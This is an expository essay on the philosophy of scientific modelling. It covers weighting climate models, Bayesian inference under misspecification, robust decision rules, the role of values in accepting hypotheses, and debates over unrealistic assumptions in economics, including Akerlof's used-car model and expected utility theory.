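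Agreement among models is better evidence when the models differ in an assumption that could have produced the result by itself. Jonah Schupbach argues similarly that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation for the earlier agreement. Parker uses his account to explain why estimates of past global warming are trustworthy. Different teams, using different data and methods, reach much the same figure. By contrast, if every climate model treated Lake Michigan as ocean, their agreement about snowfall in Grand Rapids would be weak evidence.

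For years, climate scientists mostly gave each leading model equal weight, a practice they call model democracy, although they knew the models were not truly independent. This worked tolerably until the CMIP6 generation of models. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of these had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. Evidence from past climates, modern observations and physical processes put the chance of a value that high at roughly 5%, so the share of models that give a result can't be taken as the probability of that result.

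*Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022) warns against simply averaging all the new climate models, because some of them warm too fast. The average warming they project by 2100 is 0.2°C to 0.7°C higher, depending on emissions, than the figures of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Researchers can still use the hot models to study unlikely but disastrous outcomes. They can also use them to study what happens to rainfall or crops once the world is 2°C warmer, because it matters much less for that question whether a model reaches 2°C too soon.

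### What a probability means when every candidate is false

Many scientists would rather give each model a weight than accept or reject it outright, and Bayesian statistics is a common way to set the weights. A statistician assigns each hypothesis a prior probability, then uses the data to calculate its posterior probability, which is how probable the hypothesis is given the data.

Suppose someone wants to know how often a coin lands heads, and considers only two hypotheses, two-thirds of the time and one-third of the time. She gives each a prior probability of one half. A head is twice as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the first, and each tail halves them. After 51 heads and 49 tails the odds are 2², or 4 to 1, so the first hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.8. But most people who saw the results would guess that the coin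 is fair.

Her model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true. If she knew this from the start, and if a probability is a degree of confidence that something is true, she should have given both hypotheses a probability of zero. Updating could never have changed that, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior, here zero, by a factor that depends on the data. So it is unclear what the 0.8 measures. The same problem arises for a climate scientist who gives a weight of 0.8 to a model with imaginary wetlands.

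The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that people should not read such numbers as degrees of belief that a model is true, because most statisticians do not believe their models to begin with. In their view, the 0.8 is a result calculated inside a model, and the statistician must also test whether the model as a whole could plausibly have produced the data. If the coin landed heads two-thirds of the time, 100 flips would give 51 heads or fewer only about once in a thousand tries. If it landed heads one-third of the time, 51 or more would be rarer still. She should therefore look for another hypothesis, and she could not have learned that she needed one by shifting probability between the first two.

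This is good advice, but it doesn't explain what the 0.8 means when a model passes the test and is still false. The philosopher Jan Sprenger answers that all the probabilities in such a calculation depend on a supposition. The 0.8 means that the statistician should be 80% confident in two-thirds on the supposition that one of her two hypotheses is true. She can say this without believing the supposition, just as she can work out who would win a chess game from a position that never occurred. But as with Godfrey-Smith's conditionals about imaginary gases, she needs a further reason to think the supposition is close enough to the truth before she can apply the result to the actual coin.

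The philosopher Olav Vassend considers another reading, on which the 0.8 is the probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth among those under consideration. A person can be confident of that while knowing that all the hypotheses are false. If the coin lands heads 52% of the time, two-thirds is closer than one-third, and after enough flips the posterior probability of two-thirds will approach 1. That would be correct on this reading, even though 52% is far from two-thirds. A model can therefore have a very high probability and still be inaccurate, as long as the alternatives are worse.

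However, ordinary updating does not always give sensible answers about closeness. If the coin is exactly fair, neither hypothesis is closer, yet an unremarkable 55 heads in 100 flips would give the two-thirds hypothesis a probability of 0.999. Anyone who interprets probabilities Vassend's way has to check that their method of calculating them suits that interpretation. They also have to decide how to measure closeness, since a climate model can be close to the truth about temperature and far from it about rain. Vassend concludes that whether an assignment of probabilities is rational depends partly on the user's practical interests.

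Climate scientists can weight their models without claiming that any of them is true. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026), for example, presents its Bayesian weights as a measure of how well each model agrees with historical records. Its weighted projections are higher than the unweighted average of the CMIP6 models, whereas the IPCC's adjusted projections are lower, even though both rely on past observations. McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024), in *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, warn that weighting models by temperature alone can produce unreliable projections. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) notes that scientists reduced the weight of some models when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. This makes sense if a weight measures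 how accurate a model is for a particular purpose, since the probability that a model is true should not depend on which variable is being estimated.

### A decision rule for people who distrust their model

On any of these readings, betting as if the probabilities were correct is risky. The statistician's two hypotheses together give the next flip a 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6 chance of landing heads. If she stakes £55 to win £45 on heads, she expects to gain £5 on average, but if the coin is actually fair, she will lose £5 on average.

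The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a more cautious rule from engineers, who have to design control systems that still work when their equations are slightly wrong. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and two co-authors, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, later set out principles of choice that lead to a rule of this kind for misspecified models. In its basic form, the rule gives an act the value

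min over Q of [E_Q(u) + λ·KL(Q‖P)] = −λ ln E_P[exp(−u/λ)]

where:

- u is the act's payoff, on the decision maker's own scale of value, which depends on what happens.
- P is the set of probabilities that her model gives to the possible outcomes.
- Q is any other set of probabilities for the same outcomes, and represents a way in which P might be wrong.
- E_Q(u) is the average payoff if Q is right, and E_P is an average calculated with P.
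- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. To calculate it, she takes the natural logarithm (ln) of Q's probability divided by P's for each outcome, and averages the results using Q's probabilities. It is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise.
- λ is a positive number that determines how much this distance counts.

"Min over Q" means that she uses whichever Q makes the total in the brackets smallest. She looks for probabilities that would make the act turn out badly, but the further Q is from her model, the larger the amount she adds back. She doesn't have to believe that any particular Q is correct.

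Suppose that a gamble pays 100 with a probability of 0.9, according to her model, and otherwise loses 200. She can have a sure 60 instead. The gamble's plain expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, so someone who fully trusted the model would take it. The rule gives these results:

| | Chance of losing under the worst Q | Average payoff under that Q | λ·KL(Q‖P) | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
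|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust in P | 0.10 | 70.00 | 0 | 70.00 | Gamble |
| λ = 1000 | 0.13 | 60.87 | 4.74 | 65.61 | Gamble |
| λ = 400 | 0.19 | 42.87 | 14.77 | 57.64 | Sure 60 |

The sure 60 is worth 60 whatever λ is, because it doesn't depend on any probabilities. Her choice therefore reverses between the two values of λ, at about 480.

She can use the right-hand side of the equation instead of searching for the worst Q. For λ = 400, exp(−100/400) is 0.7788 and exp(200/400) is 1.6487. Their average under P is 0.9 × 0.7788 + 0.1 × 1.6487 = 0.8658. The natural logarithm of that is −0.1441, and multiplying by −400 gives 57.6.

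The two sides are equal because one distribution, Q*, minimizes the total in the brackets. Q* is P with each outcome's probability multiplied by exp(−u/λ), which raises the share of the bad outcomes, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any Q, the total is −λ ln E_P[exp(−u/λ)] + λ·KL(Q‖Q*). The second term is never negative and is zero only when Q is Q*, so the minimum is the first term.

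λ expresses how far the decision maker is willing to rely on her model. If it is enormous, even small departures from P are too costly to consider, and the rule gives the plain expectation. As it approaches zero, she considers every Q equally, and the gamble is worth its worst outcome, −200. This number gives one precise meaning to accepting a model without believing it, since she reasons from P but allows for its being wrong. But λ is not the probability that P is true, and no value of λ is correct for everybody.

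Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing λ by asking which alternatives the data could rule out. With λ = 400, the worst Q gives a 19% chance of losing instead of the model's 10%. If she has records of only 20 similar gambles, a statistician using them to tell which figure was right would be wrong about 28% of the time, so it is reasonable to worry about 19%. With 200 records, the error rate would be only about 3%, and λ = 400 would be too cautious. This method bases λ on evidence, but she still has to decide what chance of error is low enough to rule out an alternative.

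λ also depends on the size of the stakes. At λ = 1000 she takes the gamble, but if all the payoffs are three times as large, so that she could win 300 or lose 600 or take a sure 180, the gamble is worth only about 164 and she declines it. She trusts the model exactly as much as before. Her choices would look the same if she believed P completely and simply disliked risk, because the right-hand side of the equation is a standard formula for an agent with a particular kind of risk aversion. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell which it was, so her past behaviour may not reveal her λ either. Choices between these gambles and ones with known odds, such as a roulette wheel, can help to separate the two.

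She often has more than one candidate model. Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors handle this by measuring each Q's distance from the nearest candidate. Suppose a second model puts the chance of losing at 0.12. The gamble's expected payoff under that model is 64, so the gamble beats the sure 60 under both models. But under the rule with λ = 1000, the gamble is worth only 58.9 starting from the second model, so she should take the sure 60.

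More seriously, the rule covers only outcomes to which at least one candidate model gives some probability. If P gives an outcome no chance at all, any Q that gives it some chance is infinitely far from P, so the rule excludes Q. The decision maker can therefore protect herself against a loss of 200 that is more likely than she thought, but not against a loss of 5,000 that her model leaves out. To guard against that larger loss, she has to go back to checking how the model was built and what it omits.

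### How the cost of error affects acceptance

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

A model can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose a coastal town has a model of storm surges, and dangerous flooding occurs on 4% of the nights it forecasts to be safe. The organisers of a beach concert would lose £20,000 by cancelling and £100,000 if the sea flooded their equipment. They should go ahead if the chance of a flood is below 20,000/100,000, or 20%, so they can rely on the forecast. For the town council, an unnecessary evacuation would cost £1 million, and leaving people in place during a flood would cost the equivalent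 of £50 million. Its limit is 2%, so it shouldn't rely on the same forecast alone.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything, because they can report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. Here, the forecasters could report the 4% and leave the decisions to the organisers and the council. This works when they have a long record of past forecasts to count. But when the probability comes from a model they know to be false, they must first decide that the model is good enough to take probabilities from, and that decision can also do harm if it is wrong.

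This gives model builders some responsibility for what other people do with their work. Winsberg and colleagues say that builders should be as explicit as possible about what their models are not adequate for, and that users share the duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue more generally that scientific assessment can make room for social and practical values by taking account of practical goals. This need not let people accept whatever suits them, because the council's costs determine only how low the chance of a flood must be before it relies on a forecast. They do not affect how often floods follow forecasts of a safe night.

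It can even be reasonable to rely on a model that is probably less accurate than the alternatives, if errors in one direction would do more harm than errors in the other. The woman in Bratman's example planned her house around the highest estimates for this sort of reason. An engineer designing a sea wall might use one of the hot climate models even though she thinks it probably exaggerates the warming, because a wall that is too high wastes money and one that is too low could lead to deaths. If a journalist asks her how warm the world is likely to be in 2100, she should give him a figure from a different model.

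## Unrealistic assumptions in economics

Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) is the best-known defence of judging an economic theory by how well it predicts the events it is meant to explain, and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Researchers had studied businesses and concluded that they did not try to maximise profit, although standard theory assumes that they do. Friedman thought this was irrelevant. Assuming that there is no air gives physicists the right answer for how long a ball takes to fall from a roof, but the wrong answer for a feather. Friedman thought the only way to tell whether an assumption is realistic enough is to check the predictions, so he concluded that a theory needs no other support.

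Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, agree that the predictions determine how realistic the assumptions need to be. But economists often want to know what will happen when conditions change, such as after a new tax, and then they have no past predictions to check. They need reason to think that the model worked before because its assumptions were close enough to the truth, and that the assumptions will still be close enough after the change.

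Suppose a shop buys a toy for £10 and sells it for £12.50, and a 1% rise in price always loses it about 5% of its sales. The most profitable price is then the cost multiplied by 5/(5 − 1), which is £12.50. An economist who assumes that the owner maximises profit predicts this price correctly, and does so again when the cost rises to £12 and the price to £15. But the owner just adds a quarter to the cost, because her father did, and has never tried to maximise anything. Then a rival opens online, and a 1% rise in price now loses the shop 9% of its sales. The most profitable price falls to 9/8 of the cost, or £13.50, but the owner still charges £15. The economist's prediction is now wrong, and her earlier correct predictions gave her no reason to expect that.

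Friedman's answer to such cases was that businesses that don't charge roughly the right price tend to fail. Gibbard and Varian mention later models in which firms are poor at maximising profit, but competition weeds out the worst, so that in the long run the industry behaves much as if they were good at it. This may well be true of toy shops. But because it is an argument about why the profit model works, an economist can use it to judge when to distrust the model, such as in the first months after the rival opens. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman to someone who says that a road test is the only sensible way to judge a used car, so there is no point in looking under the bonnet. The buyer does have a reason to look, because she can't test the car on every road she will ever drive on.

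Friedman may not have held the view consistently. Gibbard and Varian quote him as asking whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which is close to their own view. In *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*, Mäki recalls that Friedman's essay felt like an insult to his intelligence when he read it as a student. He later interpreted it to mean that a good theory correctly identifies the forces that matter and leaves out the rest, though he admits that hardly anyone else reads it this way.

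### Three meanings of one assumption

In 1981 Alan Musgrave argued that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, develops Musgrave's idea using the assumption that a country has no foreign trade. An economist who writes this down could mean any of the following:

- Negligibility: the country does trade, but too little to affect the answer she wants.
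- Domain: her theory is only about countries that don't trade, or hardly do.
- Heuristic: she is leaving trade out for now, to make the theory easier to develop, and will put it back later.

Suppose people spend 80p of every extra pound they earn, and the government spends an extra £1 billion. Whoever receives the money spends £800 million of it, which becomes other people's income, and they spend £640 million, and so on. Without foreign trade, total income rises by £1 billion/(1 − 0.8), or £5 billion. But if 1p of each extra pound goes on imports, that penny becomes income abroad, and the increase at home is £1 billion/(0.2 + 0.01), or about £4.8 billion. If 30p goes on imports, the increase is only £2 billion.

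For the country that spends 1p on imports, the economist can say that trade is negligible if she accepts an error of 5%. A critic then applies her theory to the country that spends 30p, where it gives two and a half times the right answer. She replies that she never meant it for countries like that, which turns the negligibility assumption into a domain assumption. When the second country's government later asks for her advice, she starts from the £5 billion and then subtracts the effect of imports, so the assumption is now heuristic.

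She has used the same sentence throughout, but the evidence that would count against her depends on what she means by it. If she means that trade is negligible, import figures can show that she is wrong. If it is a domain assumption, meaning that her theory is only about countries without trade, the figures can't refute the theory, though they can show that few such countries exist. If it is a heuristic assumption, she isn't claiming anything about any country until she has replaced it. Friedman had said that important theories generally have very unrealistic assumptions. Musgrave replied that the reverse is true of domain assumptions, because the fewer countries meet the condition, the less the theory matters.

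Mäki divides heuristic assumptions into early steps that the economist means to relax and assumptions that just keep the mathematics manageable and may never be relaxed. He also warns against defending a false assumption by replacing it with just any true statement. It may be true that assuming away trade makes the calculations easier or helped get the paper published, but these facts concern economists' work and don't describe the economy.

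### Akerlof's market for used cars

Musgrave's categories work well for foreign trade, but they are harder to apply to George Akerlof's model in *The Market for "Lemons"* (a lemon is a bad car). The model, published in 1970, is one of the most admired in economics.

Every car in the model has a quality q, which is its value in pounds to its owner. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2,000. A car of quality q is worth 1.5q to buyers, so ideally every car would be sold. But only the owner knows her car's quality, while buyers know just the average quality of the cars on sale, so all the cars have to sell at a single price p.

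An owner sells if p is more than her car is worth to her. At any price up to £2,000, the cars on offer are therefore those with qualities from 0 to p, and their average quality is p/2. An average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. Suppose buyers start by assuming that every car is for sale. The average quality would be £1,000, so they offer £1,500, and the owners of the best quarter of the cars refuse. When buyers realise this, they lower their offer, and more owners drop out:

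| Price | Share of cars on offer | Average quality on offer | Most that buyers will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,500 | 75% | £750 | £1,125 |
| £1,125 | 56% | £563 | £844 |
| £844 | 42% | £422 | £633 |
| £633 | 32% | £316 | £475 |

The price keeps falling by a quarter and never reaches a level at which anybody would buy. At a price above £2,000, all the owners would sell, but buyers would pay only £1,500. So nobody sells a car, although every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

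Akerlof then supposed that the owners can't tell good cars from bad ones either. Each owner now values her car at the average of £1,000, and each buyer values it at £1,500, so they can trade at any price in between. The market in the original model therefore collapses because the owners know something that the buyers don't.

### What the model could be about

If the model literally described the real market, nobody would ever sell a used car. An economist who accepts the model doesn't believe that, so she must be claiming something else.

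Akerlof began with the fact that cars lose much of their value as soon as they leave the showroom. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, points out that the model's result, a collapse of the market, is too strong to explain this, since nearly new cars do sell, though at low prices. Presumably Akerlof meant that real markets have a weaker tendency of the same kind, but he gave no evidence that the owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do. He said the model also helps us understand insurance, employers' treatment of minorities, dishonesty in business and lending in poor countries. He then discussed guarantees, brand names and professional licences, and suggested that they exist because they prevent such a collapse. So he counted both markets that resemble the model and markets that don't as support for it. Sugden remarks that a follower of Karl Popper, who thought that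 scientists should make claims that evidence could refute, would call this pseudo-science.

One way to defend Akerlof is to say he made no claim about real markets. On this reading, he showed only that a standard result, that people will make trades that benefit both sides, depends on what the buyers and sellers know. That is true, and economists needed to know it. Sugden calls this reading "conceptual exploration", a term he takes from Hausman, but thinks it is incomplete, because Akerlof would have had no reason to write about insurance if he was interested only in the theory.

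Akerlof's assumption that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 clearly fits none of Musgrave's categories. It isn't negligible, because other ranges give quite different results. It can't define the model's domain either, because no real market has exactly this spread. It might be heuristic, but Akerlof did not replace it with anything better, and economists learned from his paper anyway.

### Caricature

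Gibbard and Varian distinguish models meant as approximations from caricatures. In an approximation, the economist distorts as little as she can while keeping the model manageable. In a caricature, she distorts on purpose to bring out the effect of one thing. For example, Michael Spence built a model in which education doesn't make people better at their jobs. He didn't believe this, but he wanted to see how much more employers might still pay graduates because people who can get a degree tend to do the job well.

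A caricature can tell economists about a real situation, according to Gibbard and Varian, if its conclusion is robust, meaning that it would still follow if they exaggerated in other ways. Like Levins, they would test this by varying the false assumptions. Here is Akerlof's market with a few changes:

| Range of quality | Value to buyers | Price | Share of cars sold | Average quality sold (all cars) |
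|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,000 | 1.5q | none | 0% | none (1,000) |
| 500 to 2,000 | 1.5q | £1,500 | 67% | 1,000 (1,250) |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1.5q | £2,250 | 100% | 1,500 (1,500) |
| 0 to 2,000 | 2.5q | £2,500 | 100% | 1,000 (1,000) |

In the second row, owners will sell cars with qualities from 500 to 1,500 at a price of £1,500. A car of average quality in that range, 1,000, is worth exactly £1,500 to a buyer, so the market settles at that price and the best third of the cars stay unsold. In the third row, the worst car is good enough that buyers will offer £2,250 for an average one, and even the owner of the best car will sell at that price.

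So the total collapse is not robust. A weaker conclusion holds in all four rows: if the owners' private knowledge keeps any cars off the market, it keeps the best ones off. Sugden suggests that Akerlof had in mind something like the principle that all markets have less trade when one side knows more than the other, other things being equal. The last two rows are exceptions, because everybody trades as they would if nobody knew anything.

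This matters for the nearly new cars that Akerlof started with. If buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, all the cars sell as long as the worst is worth at least a third as much as the best, which seems likely for cars a few months old. If buyers value them at only 10% more, the worst has to be worth about 82% as much as the best. So to apply the model to these cars, an economist has to know how much the cars vary in value and how much more buyers value them than their owners do, as well as that the sellers are better informed.

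### Isolating one cause

Mäki thinks a model like Akerlof's can be true despite its false assumptions, because they isolate one cause from everything else. He compares this to a laboratory experiment, in which scientists remove or hold constant whatever might interfere, though economists do so by assumption. His favourite example is a model of farming that J. H. von Thünen published in 1826. Von Thünen imagined a single town on a flat, uniformly fertile plain, with no rivers and no contact with the outside world. Suppose an acre of vegetables earns £100 next to the town, less £10 for every mile the farmer has to cart them, while an acre of grain earns £60, less £3 a mile. Farmers will grow vegetables up to about 5.7 miles from the town, then grain up to 20 miles, and nothing beyond that. The model can be right about how distance affects what farmers grow even if these rings don't appear on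 any real map.

On this view, an economist who accepts Akerlof's model claims that hidden quality is a real cause and that it works in real markets as the model describes. She can believe this without believing that any market has collapsed.

Sugden objects that many of Akerlof's assumptions don't isolate anything. A modeller who assumes that there are no guarantees is removing an influence that real markets have. But one who assumes that every car is worth exactly 1.5 times as much to buyers as to sellers is making up a number because the model needs one. Sugden makes the same point about the grid in Schelling's model of segregation, by asking what one would have to take away from Norwich to turn it into a chessboard. If the economist adds all of these assumptions to her claim as conditions, she is left with mathematics that applies to no real market, but if she leaves them out, she is claiming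 more than the model can prove.

She could leave them out if each cause always made the same contribution, whatever else was going on. Forces in physics work this way, and John Stuart Mill thought social causes did too. Sugden sees no good reason to agree with Mill, and the used-car model is a counterexample. Hidden quality stops all trade when the worst car is worth nothing, stops a third of it when the worst is worth £500, and makes no difference when the worst is worth £1,000.

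Mäki could reply that the cause is present in every case, because at a low enough price the owners of good cars would always keep them, just as gravity still pulls on a book when a table is holding it up. This is a fair answer, but it reduces the claim to knowing about something that could keep good cars off the market. The economist still has to study a particular market to find out whether it does.

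### Credible worlds and analogies

Sugden himself thinks that Akerlof invented a market rather than simplifying the real one. He compares learning from an invented market to learning about one city from others. Someone who has seen racial segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar causes are probably at work there. Sugden thinks we can reason in roughly the same way from imaginary cases if they are credible, meaning that the world could have been like that given what we know about how it works. He likens these cases to realistic novels, whose readers accept that the hero is invented but object when he acts out of character.

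For the used cars, the reasoning goes like this:

1. In the model, good cars stay off the market because sellers know more than buyers.
2. In real markets, sellers do know more than buyers.
3. In real markets, good cars do tend to stay off the market.
4. So there is reason to believe that they stay off because sellers know more.

The last step is inductive, so the conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. This account fits what Akerlof did better than isolation does, since it explains why he discussed insurance and credit at such length but never stated a law. It also shows which evidence he left out, because steps 2 and 3 are claims about real markets that no model can support. In 1982, the economist Eric Bond tested step 3 for American pickup trucks and found that those bought second-hand had needed no more maintenance than trucks of a similar age and mileage that had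 never changed hands.

It is harder to say how much a model's credibility should count in its favour. Wichardt (2014), in *Models and Fictions in (Micro-)Economics*, doubts that worlds with such unrealistic features are possible at all, and asks how something imaginary can represent reality. Economists may also find a model credible mainly because they are used to its assumptions. Sugden counts it in Akerlof's favour that prices in his model settle where supply meets demand, since economists have seen this happen in many markets and experiments. That evidence supports the assumption about prices, but the model is less obviously credible about what car owners know, because Akerlof relied on his readers to agree with him.

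Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed in 2014 that economists use models as analogies. They think that much economic knowledge consists of cases rather than general rules, and they count a model as another case, alongside experiments and historical episodes. An official worried that only sick people will buy health insurance might consider Akerlof's model of the used-car market, a scheme that failed in another country, and an experiment with students, then judge which most resembles her own problem. On this view, an economist can accept Akerlof's model without claiming anything about markets in general. The official makes a claim about her own insurance market when she decides that it is similar enough to the one in the model.

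This is probably how people use Akerlof's paper. But Wichardt objects that the four economists don't explain what makes an analogy good, or why an imaginary case should count as much as a real one. The scheme that failed abroad could have succeeded, so its failure is new information about the world, whereas the outcome in Akerlof's market was fixed by the assumptions he chose. His model can show the official something she had overlooked, but it isn't evidence that her own scheme will fail.

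### Models with no claim about the world

In 2022, the same four economists described several ways in which theorists interpret their own models. A theorist may offer a model as a description, as a recommendation, or as an "analytical" exercise, which shows that economists can fit some fact into their standard framework, in which people maximise something under constraints. The four compare this last use to an architect's scale model, which tests whether a design is feasible. One of their examples concerns envy. People seem to mind when others are richer than they are, but the standard theory assumes that they care only about their own consumption. A group of theorists built a model in which parents care about their children, and the richest children get the most desirable husbands and wives. This gives parents a reason to mind how rich their neighbours are, which makes envy consistent with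 the standard theory.

Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, has no objection to pure theory. He defends a 1987 paper by Robert Aumann, who worked out whether economists can consistently assume that all the players in a game are rational, know that the others are, know that the others know it, and so on. Aumann didn't claim to be explaining anybody's behaviour. Sugden objects to theorists who do claim to explain something and withdraw the claim under pressure. The four economists report that a theorist may present a model as an explanation of real life, but call it "merely an exercise" when facing a hostile audience. They say they are only describing this practice, not defending it. Sugden calls it bad faith, particularly if the theorist returns to the bolder claim with the next audience.

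Sugden thinks that defending a theory with explanations one doesn't believe holds up research. In the 1970s, surveys found that people demand much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, which contradicted the standard theory. Its defenders suggested that people had no reason to answer surveys truthfully, or that the gap was an effect of income. Sugden and others tested these suggestions in experiments with real incentives and controls for income, and the gap remained. Sugden then imagines a defender who says that he isn't surprised, that he never found his own explanation plausible, and that he will now look for another implausible one for them to test. Nobody should have to test explanations that their own authors don't think might be true.

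Mäki makes a similar distinction. He calls a model a surrogate if economists study it to find out about the real world, and a substitute if they study it instead of the real world. He is more patient with substitutes than Sugden is, because economists can use them to develop techniques that turn out to be useful later, and because it isn't always possible to tell which kind a new model is. But neither of them would let the same person switch between treating a model as a surrogate and as a substitute depending on who is asking.

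### Reiss's paradox

In 2012 the philosopher Julian Reiss argued that economists' use of models leads to a paradox, because three claims that all seem right cannot all be true:

1. Economic models are false.
2. Economic models nevertheless explain things.
3. Only true accounts explain.

These resemble the three claims Frigg and Nguyen set out for models in general, but they are about explanation instead of acceptance. Reiss thought none of the existing replies solved the problem.

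Mäki denies the first claim, since he thinks a model with false assumptions can be true about the cause it isolates. The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott deny the second. They say that a good model makes economists feel they have explained something, but that this feeling is no guide to whether they have. In their view, a model can suggest a hypothesis to test. When the American government began to auction radio licences in the 1990s, theorists used models to propose designs, but no model covered the actual conditions, and finding a design that worked took experiments. Sugden's idea of credible worlds offers a way to deny the third claim, because on his account Akerlof explains real markets by describing one that doesn't exist. Philosophers who think falsehoods can be part of understanding would deny it too.

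Gibbard and Varian say that a model by itself is a story about cars and traders in general, and becomes true or false only when somebody applies it to particular cars. An economist might use Akerlof's model to claim that owners of nearly new cars know about faults that buyers can't see, that owners of good ones therefore tend to keep them, and that this is partly why the ones on sale are cheap. That claim doesn't include an even spread of quality or a total collapse of the market, so it could be true and help explain the price. The model shows that hidden faults could have this effect, and roughly how much the cars would have to vary. But if nearly new cars are like Bond's pickup trucks, the claim is false and the low price has some other cause, even though Akerlof's mathematics is correct.

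## What it means to say that people maximise utility

The traders in Akerlof's market know what a car is worth to them and take the better deal. Economists assume something similar about nearly everyone they model, and usually express it as the claim that people maximise utility. For choices that involve risk, the standard version rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

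### The theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It applies to a person whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
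- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some chance of getting A, and otherwise C, that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers any chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that she would get the same thing otherwise.

If her preferences meet these conditions, an economist can give every outcome x a number u(x), its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Conversely, anyone who chooses by expected utility meets all four conditions.

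Suppose the best outcome is £100 and the worst is nothing, and set u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0. Continuity implies that for any sum in between, there is a chance of £100 that a person likes just as much, and that chance is the sum's utility. If she is indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing, then u(40) = 0.5. Independence implies that she can replace £40 with that even chance in any lottery without making the lottery better or worse. Replacing every outcome in this way reduces each lottery to a single chance of £100, which equals the lottery's expected utility. She prefers a larger chance of £100 to a smaller one, so she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

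The model therefore predicts that she will take £40 over a 40% chance of £100, since 0.5 is more than 0.4, even though both are worth £40 on average. It also predicts what she will do in choices she has never faced. For example, it predicts that she will swap a 50% chance of £40, which has an expected utility of 0.25, for a 30% chance of £100, which has an expected utility of 0.3.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice of zero and unit on a temperature scale. If the economist gives £0 a utility of 10 and £100 a utility of 30, then £40 gets 20 and the predictions stay the same. £40 has half the utility of £100 on the first scale and two-thirds on the second, so neither ratio means anything. Both scales put the utility of £40 halfway between those of £0 and £100.

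### Three readings of one number

Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, contrasts this theorem with Daniel Bernoulli's theory of 1738. Bernoulli's decision maker works out how much utility each outcome would give her, multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the lottery with the highest total. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, she just picks the lottery she prefers. The economist writes down 0.5 because of the decision maker's preferences, and the fact that 0.5 is more than 0.4 is not her reason for taking the £40.

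This leaves open what u(40) = 0.5 means. On a mental reading, it measures something in her mind that causes her choices, such as how much she wants the money. On a behavioural reading, it is shorthand for her choices. On a normative reading, it is part of a standard that her choices ought to meet.

The difference shows when people break the conditions. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80% of the people they asked preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% of the same people preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. At least 45% must have made both choices, and no utilities fit both. If u(0) = 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second requires it to be less.

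When people's choices conflict with expected utility theory, someone who reads utility as a cause of choices has to conclude that these people were not weighing utilities by probabilities. Someone who reads it as a summary of choices needs a different formula. Someone who reads it as a standard for choosing well can keep the theory, because the people may have chosen badly.

### Preferences as mental states

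Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mental reading. They give the example of Franz, who leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and the office doesn't. They see economic theory as a more precise version of such everyday explanations.

They argue that our best theories of decision-making all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. In other sciences, people accept as real whatever the best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists' standard theory of particles, for example, required the Higgs boson before anyone had detected it. If economics is a normal science, economists should follow the same rule. A preference is, at least in part, something that motivates a person's actions, so whatever plays that role is presumably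 a mental state.

Dietrich and List also accuse their opponents of confusing a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Economists could likewise have only choices as evidence and still be making claims about what produces those choices.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also thinks preferences are real, but he denies that they are hidden things like electrons. According to Dietrich and List, he counts them among the things of common sense, like tables and chairs, because utility plays almost exactly the same role in economics as desire does in everyday life. Dietrich and List agree with the comparison but think a sceptic about desires would need a further argument.

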